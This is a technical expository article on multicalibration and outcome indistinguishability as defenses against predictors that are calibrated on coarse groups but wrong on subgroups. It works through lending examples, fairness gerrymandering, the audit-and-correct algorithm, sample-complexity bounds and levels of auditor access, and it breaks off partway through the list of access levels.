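# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as defenses against subgroup gaming

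## Calibration and how coarse groups can be gamed

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are mathematical guarantees for algorithms that predict probabilities. Banks and courts use such predictions to decide who receives a loan or goes free before trial. The usual check compares the average predicted rate with the rate that occurred, either across everyone who received a score or within a few large groups, such as men and women. A predictor can pass this check and still be badly wrong about identifiable subgroups within each group, and its maker may be unaware of the errors or may have introduced them deliberately. Both guarantees reduce this problem by extending the check to a very large collection of overlapping subgroups, without requiring more than a finite amount of data can support.

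### Predictors and the probabilities behind them

The basic setting has yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or whether it rains on a given day. A *predictor* is a function that gives each individual a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the outcome will be yes. The theory supposes that each individual also has a *true probability*, written p*, and that the outcome comes about as if someone tossed a coin with that probability of landing on yes. Theory papers often say that Nature tosses the coin. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, takes p* to be the probability given all the information available to the algorithm. Two borrowers with identical files therefore have the same true probability, even if one of them is about to emigrate and the lender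 doesn't know.

Nobody observes p*. A lender, for example, sees only repayments and defaults. If many borrowers have identical files, the lender can estimate p* as the fraction of them who repay. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that this method fails with modern data, where browsing histories or genomes make every file unique and an event such as one patient's five-year survival happens only once. They add that outcomes cannot even show whether Nature's probabilities are all 0 or 1, since a fully determined world whose pattern nobody can detect looks the same as a world of coin tosses.

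*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) proves a lower bound on the average length of intervals guaranteed to contain a new individual's true probability nine times in ten, with no assumptions about how the data arise. If every true probability is in fact 0.5 and no two files coincide, the average length must be at least 0.9, however many cases the statistician has seen. Reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval the tenth achieves that length without using any data. Assumptions, such as that similar files have similar probabilities, can allow shorter intervals, but they may be false.

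Forecasters therefore fall back on a standard that needs only outcomes. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every probability v it uses, the outcome occurs in a fraction v of the cases that receive that probability. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60 percent of the days with a 60 percent forecast. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v, where x is the case, p(x) the prediction and y the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

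Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate the value of calibration with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew p*, the true probability of rain, would carry the umbrella whenever p* was at least 0.1, the point at which the expected losses 0.1 × (1 − p*) and 0.9 × p* are equal. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast does best by applying the same rule to the forecast.

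Calibration is still a weak property. Two calibrated predictors can give 60 percent and 30 percent for the same day, because each groups that day with a different set of other days. A predictor that gives every case the overall average is also perfectly calibrated. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that getting within ε of calibration this way takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, which is the number needed to estimate one average.

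### A flat score for a mixed group

Suppose a bank scores a hundred borrowers from a legally protected group. Fifty have a true repayment probability of 0.8 and fifty have 0.2, but the bank scores them all at 0.5. On average 50 of the 100 repay, so the score is calibrated on the group. The bank lends only to people who score at least 0.6, so it refuses everyone, including the fifty who are likely to repay. If it scored borrowers by their true probabilities, it would be just as well calibrated and would lend to those fifty. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the term *algorithmic stereotyping* in *Low-Degree Multicalibration* for the general pattern in which everyone in a varied group receives much the same prediction.

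Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the flat score as a way to discriminate while satisfying calibration, and they allow that it can result from neglect as well as malice. In their mortgage example, the members of some community are on average poor and unlikely to repay. A learning procedure that maximizes the bank's returns may focus on distinguishing among applicants from other groups, where the bank has more to gain, and give everyone in this community the same low score. The refusals can then perpetuate themselves, because a bank that has made few loans in the community has few examples from which to learn which members repay.

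Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, relate the deliberate version to *redlining*, the illegal practice of refusing loans by district, which is older than machine learning. A bank that wants to turn away minority applicants can score on neighborhood alone and ignore income and credit history. As long as majority and minority applicants from the same neighborhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups, and the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy people who live in a high-risk area. An inexperienced designer could produce the same scores by forgetting to include the same information, so an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

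Coarse scoring can also work in a group's favor, if the group's average is above the cut-off. In the example of the hundred borrowers, a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.6 would give loans to all of them, including the bad risks. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) compares redlining, in which the lender ignores information about the group it dislikes, with a pretrial case in which the decision maker ignores information about the group it prefers.

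A bank that adopts a flat score to satisfy a regulator who checks calibration group by group illustrates *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize it as a target. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the law to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when they are used for control. Their mildest illustration is a basketball team that drafts on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest recruits will on average be less able than a coach would expect from the general trend. Calibration on a protected group was supposed to indicate that its members were treated accurately, but the bank's flat score meets the calibration requirement without being accurate for them.

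Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, analyze a nearly identical lending case, with a cut-off of 0.7, and blame the harm on missing information. Their remedy is to *refine* the predictor. One predictor refines another if, for every v, it averages v over the cases that the coarser predictor scores v. The true probabilities refine the flat score, since 0.8 and 0.2 in equal numbers average 0.5. They prove that, at any fixed acceptance rate, decisions based on a refinement are at least as good on three common measures of error.

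Suppose the bank must lend to exactly fifty of the hundred borrowers. With the flat score it can only draw lots, and it should expect 25 repayments. With the true probabilities it expects 40. The share of eventual repayers who get a loan rises from 50 to 80 percent, and the share of eventual defaulters who get one falls from 50 to 20 percent. Better information thus helps both the bank and the good borrowers. Even so, neglect may be a more plausible explanation for the flat score in some cases than it might seem, because someone has to look for the gain in a group that may be a small part of the business.

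### Fairness gerrymandering

An obvious repair is to check more groups, but checking them one attribute at a time is not enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an example about approvals rather than probabilities. In an imagined population, black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. A classifier approves every black man and every white woman and nobody else. It approves half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants, so an auditor who checks race and then gender finds equal approval rates.

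If the four combinations of race and gender are equally large, a lender who refuses every black woman but keeps approval rates equal across races and across genders must also refuse every white man. When the sizes differ, the lender can single out one of these groups. Each cell in the table below shows approvals out of applicants.

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 25 of 50 |
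| White | 50 of 110 | 25 of 40 | 75 of 150 |
| Both races | 75 of 150 | 25 of 50 | 100 of 200 |

Every total comes to exactly one half, and no black woman gets a loan.

The same trick works with calibration. Suppose that, in the earlier example of four equal quarters, black men and white women repay with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.2. A score of 0.5 for everyone is then calibrated among men, among women, among black applicants and among white applicants, even though it is off by 0.3 from each person's repayment probability.

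Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced violations of this sort on real data, though nobody intended them. It is harder to say how common the pattern is, partly because audits can detect it where it doesn't exist. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tests a common audit rule that flags a combination of identities when it fares worse than each identity alone. Two biases that simply add together are enough to trigger the rule. On synthetic data with no genuine interaction between identities, it flagged 66 of 738 combinations on average.

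They then compared the effect of each combination with the sum of its separate effects, and audited thirteen open language models on ten thousand invented Indian personas. About 3 percent of the combinations departed from the sum. Gender identity crossed with sexual orientation had the largest interaction in every model. The audit covered only pairs of attributes and measured what the models attribute to people, so it is a loose guide to lending or bail. The results suggest that real interactions are a small minority of combinations, but that an auditor should not skip them.

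### Why not every subgroup

Single attributes may be too coarse, but only a perfect predictor can match the average true probability in every possible subgroup. One such subgroup is everyone whose prediction is too low. Its average prediction is also too low, so the match fails unless the subgroup is empty. The same argument applies to people whose predictions are too high. The predictor must therefore equal p* for everyone, and Barber's result rules out pinning down p* from data without further assumptions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also conclude that protecting every subpopulation would essentially require perfect predictions, and that no small sample contains enough information for them.

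An auditor who works from recorded outcomes faces a cruder form of the problem. Suppose the bank correctly scores its good borrowers at 0.8, lends to all fifty, and forty repay. The ten who defaulted are also a subgroup, and the bank gave them 0.8 although none of them repaid. Kearns and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, noting that anyone can accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified, a group that can be identified only after the fact. Enforcing fairness for such groups would fit the classifier to noise.

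The number of groups roughly determines whether an auditor can check them all. To estimate one average per group, all to within ε, an auditor needs a sample that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Kearns and colleagues observe that d protected attributes define 2^d groups and that about d/ε² people are enough for all of them. Eighteen attributes therefore define 262,144 groups but require only about 18/ε² people. However, a sample of n people with distinct files has 2^n subsets. By the same formula, checking every subset would require about n/ε² people, which is more than n for any ε below 1.

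Requiring the subgroups to be large does not help by itself. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) studies intervals that predict a numerical outcome, such as a patient's fall in blood pressure. The intervals must be right 95 percent of the time within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone intervals that are right 99.5 percent of the time. Even if all the errors, 0.5 percent of the population, fell inside one subgroup of a tenth, only 5 percent of its members would receive a wrong interval. These intervals are very wide, and the paper proves that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data. It therefore restricts which subgroups count, for instance to patients who resemble one another by some measure of distance. How much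 wider the intervals must be then depends on how complex the permitted class of subgroups is.

Even a restricted list of subgroups can include some with too few members to measure disparities reliably. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses "resolution limit" for the point at which a subgroup's sampling error exceeds the disparity being measured. For an approval rate near one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points with a hundred members and 25 with four. Beyond the resolution limit, a training method that penalizes every gap will lose accuracy by correcting gaps that are only noise. The paper proposes penalizing only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain.

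Multicalibration protects the sufficiently large subgroups that a computationally bounded class of procedures can pick out from an individual's data. The class might include all combinations of four attributes, or all small decision trees, which sort people by a short series of questions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues justify this restriction by imagining an auditor who, after seeing the outcomes, produces a set of people who did better than predicted. The learner may have been lazy, or those people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the learner responsible for every set it could have identified efficiently from the available data, and for no others.

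By that standard, the bank can't be faulted over the ten unlucky defaulters, whom nobody could have identified in advance. It can be faulted over the fifty good borrowers if something in their files, such as income or payment history, sets them apart. If the files record only group membership, no computation can separate good borrowers from bad, and the flat score of 0.5 passes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues concede that the guarantee may mean little when the data is this poor. A bank that ignored income data it held would fail the test, but it could pass by deliberately never collecting that data.

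## Multicalibration and the audit-and-correct algorithm

If a bank must answer for every subgroup it could have identified, someone has to specify those subgroups and how much error to tolerate in them, then find and correct the errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define multicalibration formally, fixing both the subgroups and the tolerance. Their algorithm alternates between auditing a predictor and correcting it, and they prove that it always finishes, whatever the true probabilities are.

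### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The definitions start from a *group class* C, a collection of possibly overlapping groups. They also include a tolerance α, such as 0.05, because estimates from data are never exact.

A predictor is *multiaccurate* if, in every group S in the class, the average prediction is within α of the average true probability, that is, |E[p(x) − p*(x) | x ∈ S]| ≤ α. In a large group, the average outcome is close to the average true probability, so an auditor can check the condition from records.

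Errors can still cancel inside a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a group in which everyone has a true probability of 0.5. A predictor that assigns 1 to half the members and 0 to the rest has the right average, but it separates people whose true probabilities are the same.

*Multicalibration* applies the same check to each *cell*, the members of a group S who receive the same prediction v. A predictor is α-multicalibrated if, in every group, the average true probability in each cell is within α of v, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the group's members. In symbols, |v − E[p*(x) | x ∈ S, p(x) = v]| ≤ α. The group in the example has cells at v = 1 and v = 0, and both are off by 0.5.

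Multicalibration exempts a fraction α of each group because some cells are too small to estimate. The algorithm sorts predictions into intervals of width λ, so a group has at most 1/λ cells, and the auditor skips any cell with less than a fraction αλ of the group's members. The skipped cells together hold at most a fraction α of the group. If α and λ are both 0.1, then in a group of 1,000 people the auditor skips cells of fewer than 10, and up to 100 people could receive unchecked predictions.

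Another parameter, γ, sets the minimum size of a group as a share of the population. If γ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 applicants, the definition does not cover a group of 400. The bank could give all 400 a score of 0.5 even if every one of them were certain to repay. Checks on larger groups that contain them help only a little, because those checks average over many other people too.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure each error relative to the size of its cell to prevent a form of gaming. If they measured errors relative to the whole population instead, a predictor could spread a group across so many distinct predictions that every cell would be tiny and no error in it would count for much.

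Some later definitions still use the population-wide scale. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, multiply the gap in each cell by the cell's share of the population and require the product to be at most ε. With ε at 0.01, a group that makes up 4 percent of the population and receives a single score can be off by 0.25. They also prove a stronger guarantee, with a tolerance of ε times the square root of the group's share, which cuts the permitted error for this group to 0.05 but takes about 1/ε times as much data. A claim that a predictor is multicalibrated therefore means little for small groups without the scale of the tolerance.

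### Finding and correcting errors

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Give everyone the prediction 0.5.
2. Search all the groups for a cell that is large enough to count and whose average prediction differs from its average true probability, as estimated from outcomes, by more than the tolerance.
3. Add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that cell. Set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
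4. Return to step 2, and stop when no such cell remains.

Groups overlap, so one correction can undo part of another. Raising the scores of people with steady jobs may leave tenants' scores too high, and lowering tenants' scores may then leave some people with steady jobs too low. The proof that the corrections eventually stop uses the average squared difference between the predictions and the true probabilities, which nobody can observe but every correction reduces.

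Let m be the cell's share of the population, and let d be the average true probability in the cell minus the average prediction. For a member with true probability p* and prediction p, adding d to the prediction changes the squared error from (p* − p)² to (p* − p − d)², a decrease of 2d(p* − p) − d². Since p* − p averages d over the cell, the squared error falls by an average of 2d² − d² = d² within the cell and m × d² over the whole population. If a corrected prediction is outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to p*.

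Since all predictions start at 0.5, the squared error starts at no more than 0.25, and it can't go below 0. Every cell that the auditor corrects has a share of at least αλγ and a gap of more than α, so each correction reduces the squared error by more than α³λγ. The algorithm therefore makes at most 1/(4α³λγ) corrections. With α and λ at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, the limit is 50,000. This limit does not depend on the number of groups in the class.

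A correction still helps when the auditor's estimate of the gap is wrong, as long as it is off by less than the gap itself. If the estimate differs from the true gap d by e, the squared error falls by m × (d² − e²). The auditor can also track progress in the records. The average squared difference between predictions and outcomes is expected to exceed the unobservable squared error by the average of p*(1 − p*), which doesn't depend on the predictor, so both are expected to fall by the same amount.

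### The hundred borrowers

The algorithm can repair the bank's flat score for its hundred borrowers, of whom fifty have a true repayment probability of 0.8 and fifty have 0.2. Suppose the class contains two groups. One is everyone, and the other is the people who have worked for at least five years, who happen to be exactly the fifty borrowers with a probability of 0.8. For simplicity, assume the auditor knows the averages exactly.

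| Correction | Cell | Share m | Gap d | Good borrowers' score | Bad borrowers' score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1 | Five years in work, score 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| 2 | Everyone, score 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

At first, the check on everyone finds nothing wrong, which is how the flat score satisfied the regulator. The check on people with five years in work finds the gap of 0.3. Once their scores move to 0.8, only the bad borrowers still score 0.5, so the check on everyone now finds them. No group in the class describes the bad borrowers directly, and the auditor can isolate them only because the cells depend on the current predictions as well as the groups.

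An algorithm that enforces only multiaccuracy takes more steps and stops before the scores are correct. It first makes the same correction for the good borrowers, which leaves the average score of everyone at 0.65, or 0.15 too high. It then lowers every score by 0.15, which puts the good borrowers at 0.65 and the bad ones at 0.35. The good borrowers' scores are now too low, so the next correction returns them to 0.8. Each of these three corrections halves the squared error. The average score of everyone is now 0.575, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 of the right figure, so the algorithm stops and the bad borrowers keep a score of 0.35.

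Real attributes separate good borrowers from bad ones less cleanly. Suppose only 40 of the good borrowers have five years in work, along with 10 of the bad ones. The average true probability is then 0.68 in that group and 0.32 among the rest. The multicalibration algorithm makes two corrections of 0.18 and ends with those two scores and a squared error of 0.0576. At a cut-off of 0.6, the bank still refuses ten good borrowers, because no group in the class separates them from the 40 bad ones who share their score. If the auditor adds another group, such as people with no missed payments, the algorithm can resume from where it stopped.

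### Size and accuracy of the result

The limit on the number of corrections also limits how complicated the final predictor can be. Each correction adds a fixed number to the prediction if the person is in a certain group and the current prediction is near a certain value. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure complexity by the size of a *circuit*, a network of elementary logic operations. If circuits of size s can decide membership in every group, then a circuit of size O(s/α⁴γ) can compute a multicalibrated predictor, where O omits a constant factor.

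This holds however complicated the true probabilities are and however many groups the class contains. The result is remarkable as theory, because it isn't obvious from the definition that a short description exists. But the bound is large in practice: with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, 1/(α⁴γ) is 200,000.

Multicalibration also requires little loss of accuracy. Some other fairness criteria do conflict with accuracy, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show why with forecasts for two cities. A forecaster gives a 0.8 chance of rain for each of ten days in city A and 0.2 for each of ten days in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city. The mayor of A may still complain that the sunny days there were given a much higher chance of rain than the sunny days in B, and a criterion that compares only the days that turned out sunny would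 support the complaint. The true probabilities satisfy multicalibration for every group class, so multicalibration never creates this kind of conflict.

To protect the accuracy of an existing predictor h, they add a group to the class for the people at each level of h's predictions. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the enlarged class has an average squared error less than 6α above that of h. This guarantee is useless at α = 0.1, where 6α is 0.6, because a constant prediction of 0.5 never has an error above 0.25. At α = 0.005, the allowed increase is only 0.03. They also prove that the error falls by at least the average squared difference between the new predictions and h's, minus 4α + λ, so large changes improve accuracy.

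### The auditor's search

The search for a bad cell takes the most computation of any part of the algorithm. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, combinations of four attributes can define about 63 million groups. The data needed grow only with the logarithm of that number, about 18, but the running time of a search that checks the groups one by one grows with the number itself.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster search amounts to *weak agnostic learning*, a known problem in learning theory. In ordinary *agnostic learning*, a learner receives labeled examples and a class of simple rules, and must do about as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule fits the labels poorly. In the weak version, if some rule in the class has at least a certain correlation with the labels, the learner must return a rule, not necessarily from the class, that has some smaller correlation with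 them.

An auditor faces this problem when checking, for example, the borrowers whose score is 0.5. The auditor labels each one with the outcome minus the score, which is +0.5 for those who repay and −0.5 for those who default. If the score is too low for people with five years in work, membership in that group correlates with the labels, and a weak agnostic learner will return some rule that also correlates with the labels. The rule may not match any group in the class, but shifting the predictions in line with it still reduces the squared error, so the proof that the process ends still holds.

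Weak agnostic learning also reduces to multicalibration. To solve a weak agnostic learning problem, one can treat the labels as outcomes, train a multicalibrated predictor on them, and answer yes wherever the prediction exceeds one half. If some group correlates with the labels, multicalibration forces the predictions away from one half for enough people that these answers also correlate with the labels. Multicalibration therefore can't avoid the difficulty of the learning problem, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm for it needs worst-case time that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups.

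An auditor who finds no violation can conclude that none exceeds the tolerance only if they have checked every group or used a learner that provably works for the class. Otherwise the search may have missed one. A richer class of groups offers more protection in theory, but it also makes missed violations more likely.

### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues point out that ordinary least-squares regression on the group indicators is enough. They propose a sequence of increasingly strict conditions from multiaccuracy to full multicalibration. The second requires the errors, weighted by the prediction, to average to about zero in every group, so that E[c(x) p(x)(y − p(x))] ≈ 0, where c(x) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others.

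This extra condition prevents overconfidence, in the sense that the average of p(x)² in a group can't noticeably exceed the average of p*(x)². The predictor that assigns 1 and 0 to people whose true probability is 0.5 fails, because its average p(x)² is 0.5 and the average p*(x)² is 0.25.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, study a different compromise, called *calibrated multiaccuracy*. The predictor must be multiaccurate on the class and calibrated on the population as a whole, but not within each group. They construct a case in which some rule in the class has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, but the output of one multiaccurate predictor cannot be converted into answers that have any correlation with the outcomes. If a multiaccurate predictor is also calibrated overall, answering yes wherever its prediction exceeds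 one half does at least as well as the best rule in the class. Adding overall calibration takes little extra work.

The compromise does not protect subgroups as multicalibration does. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and half of each group receives a score of 0.6 and half receives 0.4. The true repayment probabilities for these scores are 0.8 and 0.2 in A, but 0.4 and 0.6 in B. Each group's average score matches its average true probability, 0.5, and across the population each score matches the average true probability of the people who receive it. Yet in B, people with the higher score are less likely to repay than those with the lower score. Checking each group's cells would reveal this.

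### How much data it takes

Most recent results on data requirements measure a group's error by adding up the absolute gaps across all prediction levels, with each cell's gap weighted by the cell's share of the population. The multicalibration error is the largest such total for any group in the class, and the aim is to keep it below ε. Because the total covers every level, spreading people across many levels does not hide the errors.

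*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the minimum number of cases needed for multicalibration grows as 1/ε³ as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.01 requires a million cases for multicalibration and ten thousand for plain calibration. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, converted to the same measure, needs about 1/ε⁷. Methods in between reached 1/ε⁴.

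A rough count explains why the number of cases needed grows as 1/ε³. A predictor that follows the truth to within ε needs about 1/ε distinct levels, and estimating the average at each level takes about 1/ε² cases there. Plain calibration avoids the first factor because a predictor can be calibrated while giving everyone the same prediction. The proof of the lower bound uses about 1/ε types of case, whose true probabilities rise in uneven steps, and a small collection of groups that together rule out merging neighboring steps. A learner with a low multicalibration error could recover the height of every step, which requires at least roughly 1/ε³ cases.

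The 1/ε³ rate applies only when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, though very slow growth is enough. If the number of groups stays fixed, the learner can split the population into every combination of memberships and estimate one average for each. The number of samples needed is then on the order of 1/ε² times the number of combinations, which is at most 1,024 for ten groups.

Until 2026, the methods that reached 1/ε³ produced *randomized* predictors, which draw a score at random each time, so two borrowers with identical files could receive different scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves the same rate with a fixed score for each file. The best earlier deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶.

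They explain the difficulty with two equally common files, one of which always leads to the outcome no and the other always to yes. For the first file, a randomized predictor gives yes a probability of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it gives 2/3 two times out of three and 1/3 otherwise. A third of the cases that receive 1/3 have the outcome yes, as do two thirds of those that receive 2/3, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if it draws once for each file and keeps the result, its calibration error is at least 1/6.

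Drawing once is harmless when no file is common, because the errors average out. When a file is very common, the learner can estimate its probability directly. Files of intermediate frequency are the hard case. To handle them, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for every file's true probability, which is narrow for common files and runs from 0 to 1 for files not in the data. The randomized predictor may choose only values near the interval, so the more common a file is, the less a single draw can change.

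Their method goes through the group class one group at a time. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies classes too large for that. The learner can use only a search procedure, which takes a list of weighted cases and returns the group that fits them best. Let d be the *VC dimension*, a measure of the class's complexity that is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. With the search procedure, the learner needs about d/ε³ cases, while a learner who can list the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². At ε = 0.1 and d = 100, that is 100,000 cases compared with roughly 11,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

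Okoroafor proves that no method restricted to a reasonable number of searches can do much better for classes of about this complexity. The proof hides a few revealing groups among an enormous number of random decoys. Whatever weights the learner submits, some decoy fits them at least as well as the revealing groups do, and the search returns the decoy. The learner therefore has to get the missing information from extra cases.

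Auditing a predictor for multicalibration can be computationally harder than training a multicalibrated one. To find the group with the largest total error, an auditor has to allow for the score being too high at some levels and too low at others, and with 20 levels there are about a million such patterns. Okoroafor shows that for some classes of groups, even approximating the answer is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This holds even where a single search for the best-fitting group is fast, which lets a learner train a multicalibrated predictor efficiently.

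A regulator can get around this by measuring a stricter quantity, the *swap* error, which takes the worst group separately at each prediction level. This requires only two searches per level, or 40 for 20 levels, but it needs more data. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a low value means the ordinary error is low too. A high value is less conclusive, because the swap error can exceed the ordinary error by a factor as large as the number of levels.

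The number of cases needed also rises with the number of quantities to predict. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that wants to predict a patient's expected length of stay, its variability, and the chance of an unusually long stay, as expressed by the skewness. The variance can't always be multicalibrated alone. If one type of patient always stays one day and another always stays two, the variance within each type is 0, but the variance of an equal mix is 0.25, so no single prediction is right for both the separate types and the mix. Predicting the mean as well removes the conflict. For k linked quantities, with k at least 2, the number of cases grows as 1/ε^(k+2), so the hospital's three predictions need on the order of 1/ε⁵ cases.

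### Cases that arrive one at a time

All these figures apply to cases drawn independently from one fixed population. In the *online* setting, a forecaster predicts T cases in sequence, and an adversary may choose the outcomes. The usual measure is the total calibration error over the sequence. Known algorithms keep total multicalibration error to about T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million cases, and *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

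Even an honest forecaster who knows every true probability runs into this limit. Suppose the forecaster rounds each probability to one of m levels. Rounding adds an error of up to about T/m, and random variation in the outcomes adds about √(mT). The two are equal when m is T^(1/3), and each is then about T^(2/3).

For plain calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better by misreporting, so that a deliberate error cancels earlier bad luck. How much better is unknown, but over T cases the total calibration error must still grow at least as fast as T^0.54389, or about 1,800 for a million cases. The lower bound for multicalibration removes this benefit with only three groups, which depend on the predictions as well as the cases. They contain the cases where the prediction is well above, well below, or close to the true probability. Deliberate errors in opposite directions fall into different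 groups and can't cancel, so frequent misreporting adds to the error, while honest reporting still leaves the errors due to luck.

If groups depend only on the case and not on the prediction, the same bound holds once there are about (log T)³ of them. For a fixed number of such groups, there is no gap between the two problems, because the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for every combination of memberships. The T^(2/3) rate is also a worst case. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) gives a single efficient algorithm whose error ranges from about √T on easy sequences to T^(2/3) on the hardest. A sequence is easy when the groups can express a good prediction of the average outcome.

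## Outcome indistinguishability and four levels of auditor access

Multicalibration compares averages, one for each group and score. An auditor could analyze the same records in many other ways, and it isn't obvious that a multicalibrated predictor would hold up under all of them. Dwork and colleagues therefore judge a predictor by whether an auditor with limited computing power can tell real outcomes from outcomes the predictor generated. This requirement is equivalent to multicalibration if the auditor has only records, but it becomes much stricter if the auditor can also query the predictor. Dwork and colleagues use this difference to argue that auditors should have the right to make queries.

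### Real and simulated outcomes

A predictor's probabilities can be used to simulate outcomes. A borrower with a score of 0.7 gets a simulated outcome of yes with probability 0.7. Doing this for every borrower produces a second set of records, with the same files but simulated outcomes. If the scores are good, the simulated records should look like the real ones.

The standard for "look like" comes from cryptography. Two sources of data are *computationally indistinguishable* if no efficient algorithm behaves noticeably differently on one than on the other, even if the sources are very different. A good cipher, for example, turns a message into text that is not random but that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random symbols.

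In the version for predictions, a *distinguisher* is an algorithm that receives a case and an outcome, sometimes with information about the predictor, and answers 1 or 0. A predictor p satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* (OI) for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if for every distinguisher A in the class

|Pr[A(x, y*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Here x is a random case, y* is its real outcome, and ỹ is a simulated outcome that is yes with probability p(x). The p after the semicolon stands for whatever access A has to the predictor. The difference between the two probabilities is the distinguisher's *advantage*, and a predictor *fools* a distinguisher if the advantage is at most ε. Only whether A answers 1 equally often in both cases matters, so an answer of 1 does not mean that the predictor has passed, as it would in a forecast test.

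A distinguisher that answers 1 when a borrower has worked for at least five years and has repaid can tell real outcomes from those simulated with the bank's flat score of 0.5. Half of the hundred borrowers have worked that long, and 80 percent of those repay, so on real outcomes it answers 1 for 40 percent of borrowers. On simulated outcomes only half of those long-employed borrowers repay, so it answers 1 for 25 percent. Its advantage is 0.15, so the flat score fails at any smaller tolerance. A distinguisher that ignores the files and answers 1 for every repayment has no advantage, because half of the borrowers repay in both sets of records.

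If the class contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage equals the average absolute difference between p and p*, as Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) explain in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. For the flat score, that difference is 0.3. The distinguisher that achieves it outputs 1 when someone with five years in work repays or when anyone else defaults.

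A smaller class of distinguishers determines which errors count. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must recognize obstructions. With limited data, the best available error rate may be 1 percent, and all the errors could be on parked vehicles rather than on leaves. Distinguishers that can recognize large obstructions would detect this. Hu and colleagues argue that a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one where both are 0.1.

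Dwork and colleagues show that comparing the probabilities themselves, by giving the distinguisher the real outcome along with either p(x) or p*(x), would be too demanding. Consider a distinguisher that answers 0 with probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the probability it receives. If every true probability is 0 or 1, it never answers 0 when it receives p*(x), but when it receives p(x), it answers 0 at a rate equal to the predictor's average error. This one simple distinguisher would therefore force the predictor to match p*.

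A predictor can pass a test that compares outcomes even if the true probabilities are infeasible to compute. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient algorithm can tell which are which. If a predictor gives everyone a 0.5 chance of survival, no efficient distinguisher can tell outcomes sampled from its predictions apart from the real ones.

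### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues explain the auditor's access using the example of a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes. The four versions of OI differ in what else the board can access.

1. In *no-access OI*, the board has only the files and outcomes.
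2. In *sample-access OI*, it also has the program's prediction for each patient in the sample.
3. In *oracle-access OI*, it can query the program about any patient, including patients who are not in the sample.
4. In *code-access OI*, it can read the program's code.

A board with more access can do everything a board with less access can, as long as it has the computing power to run the code.

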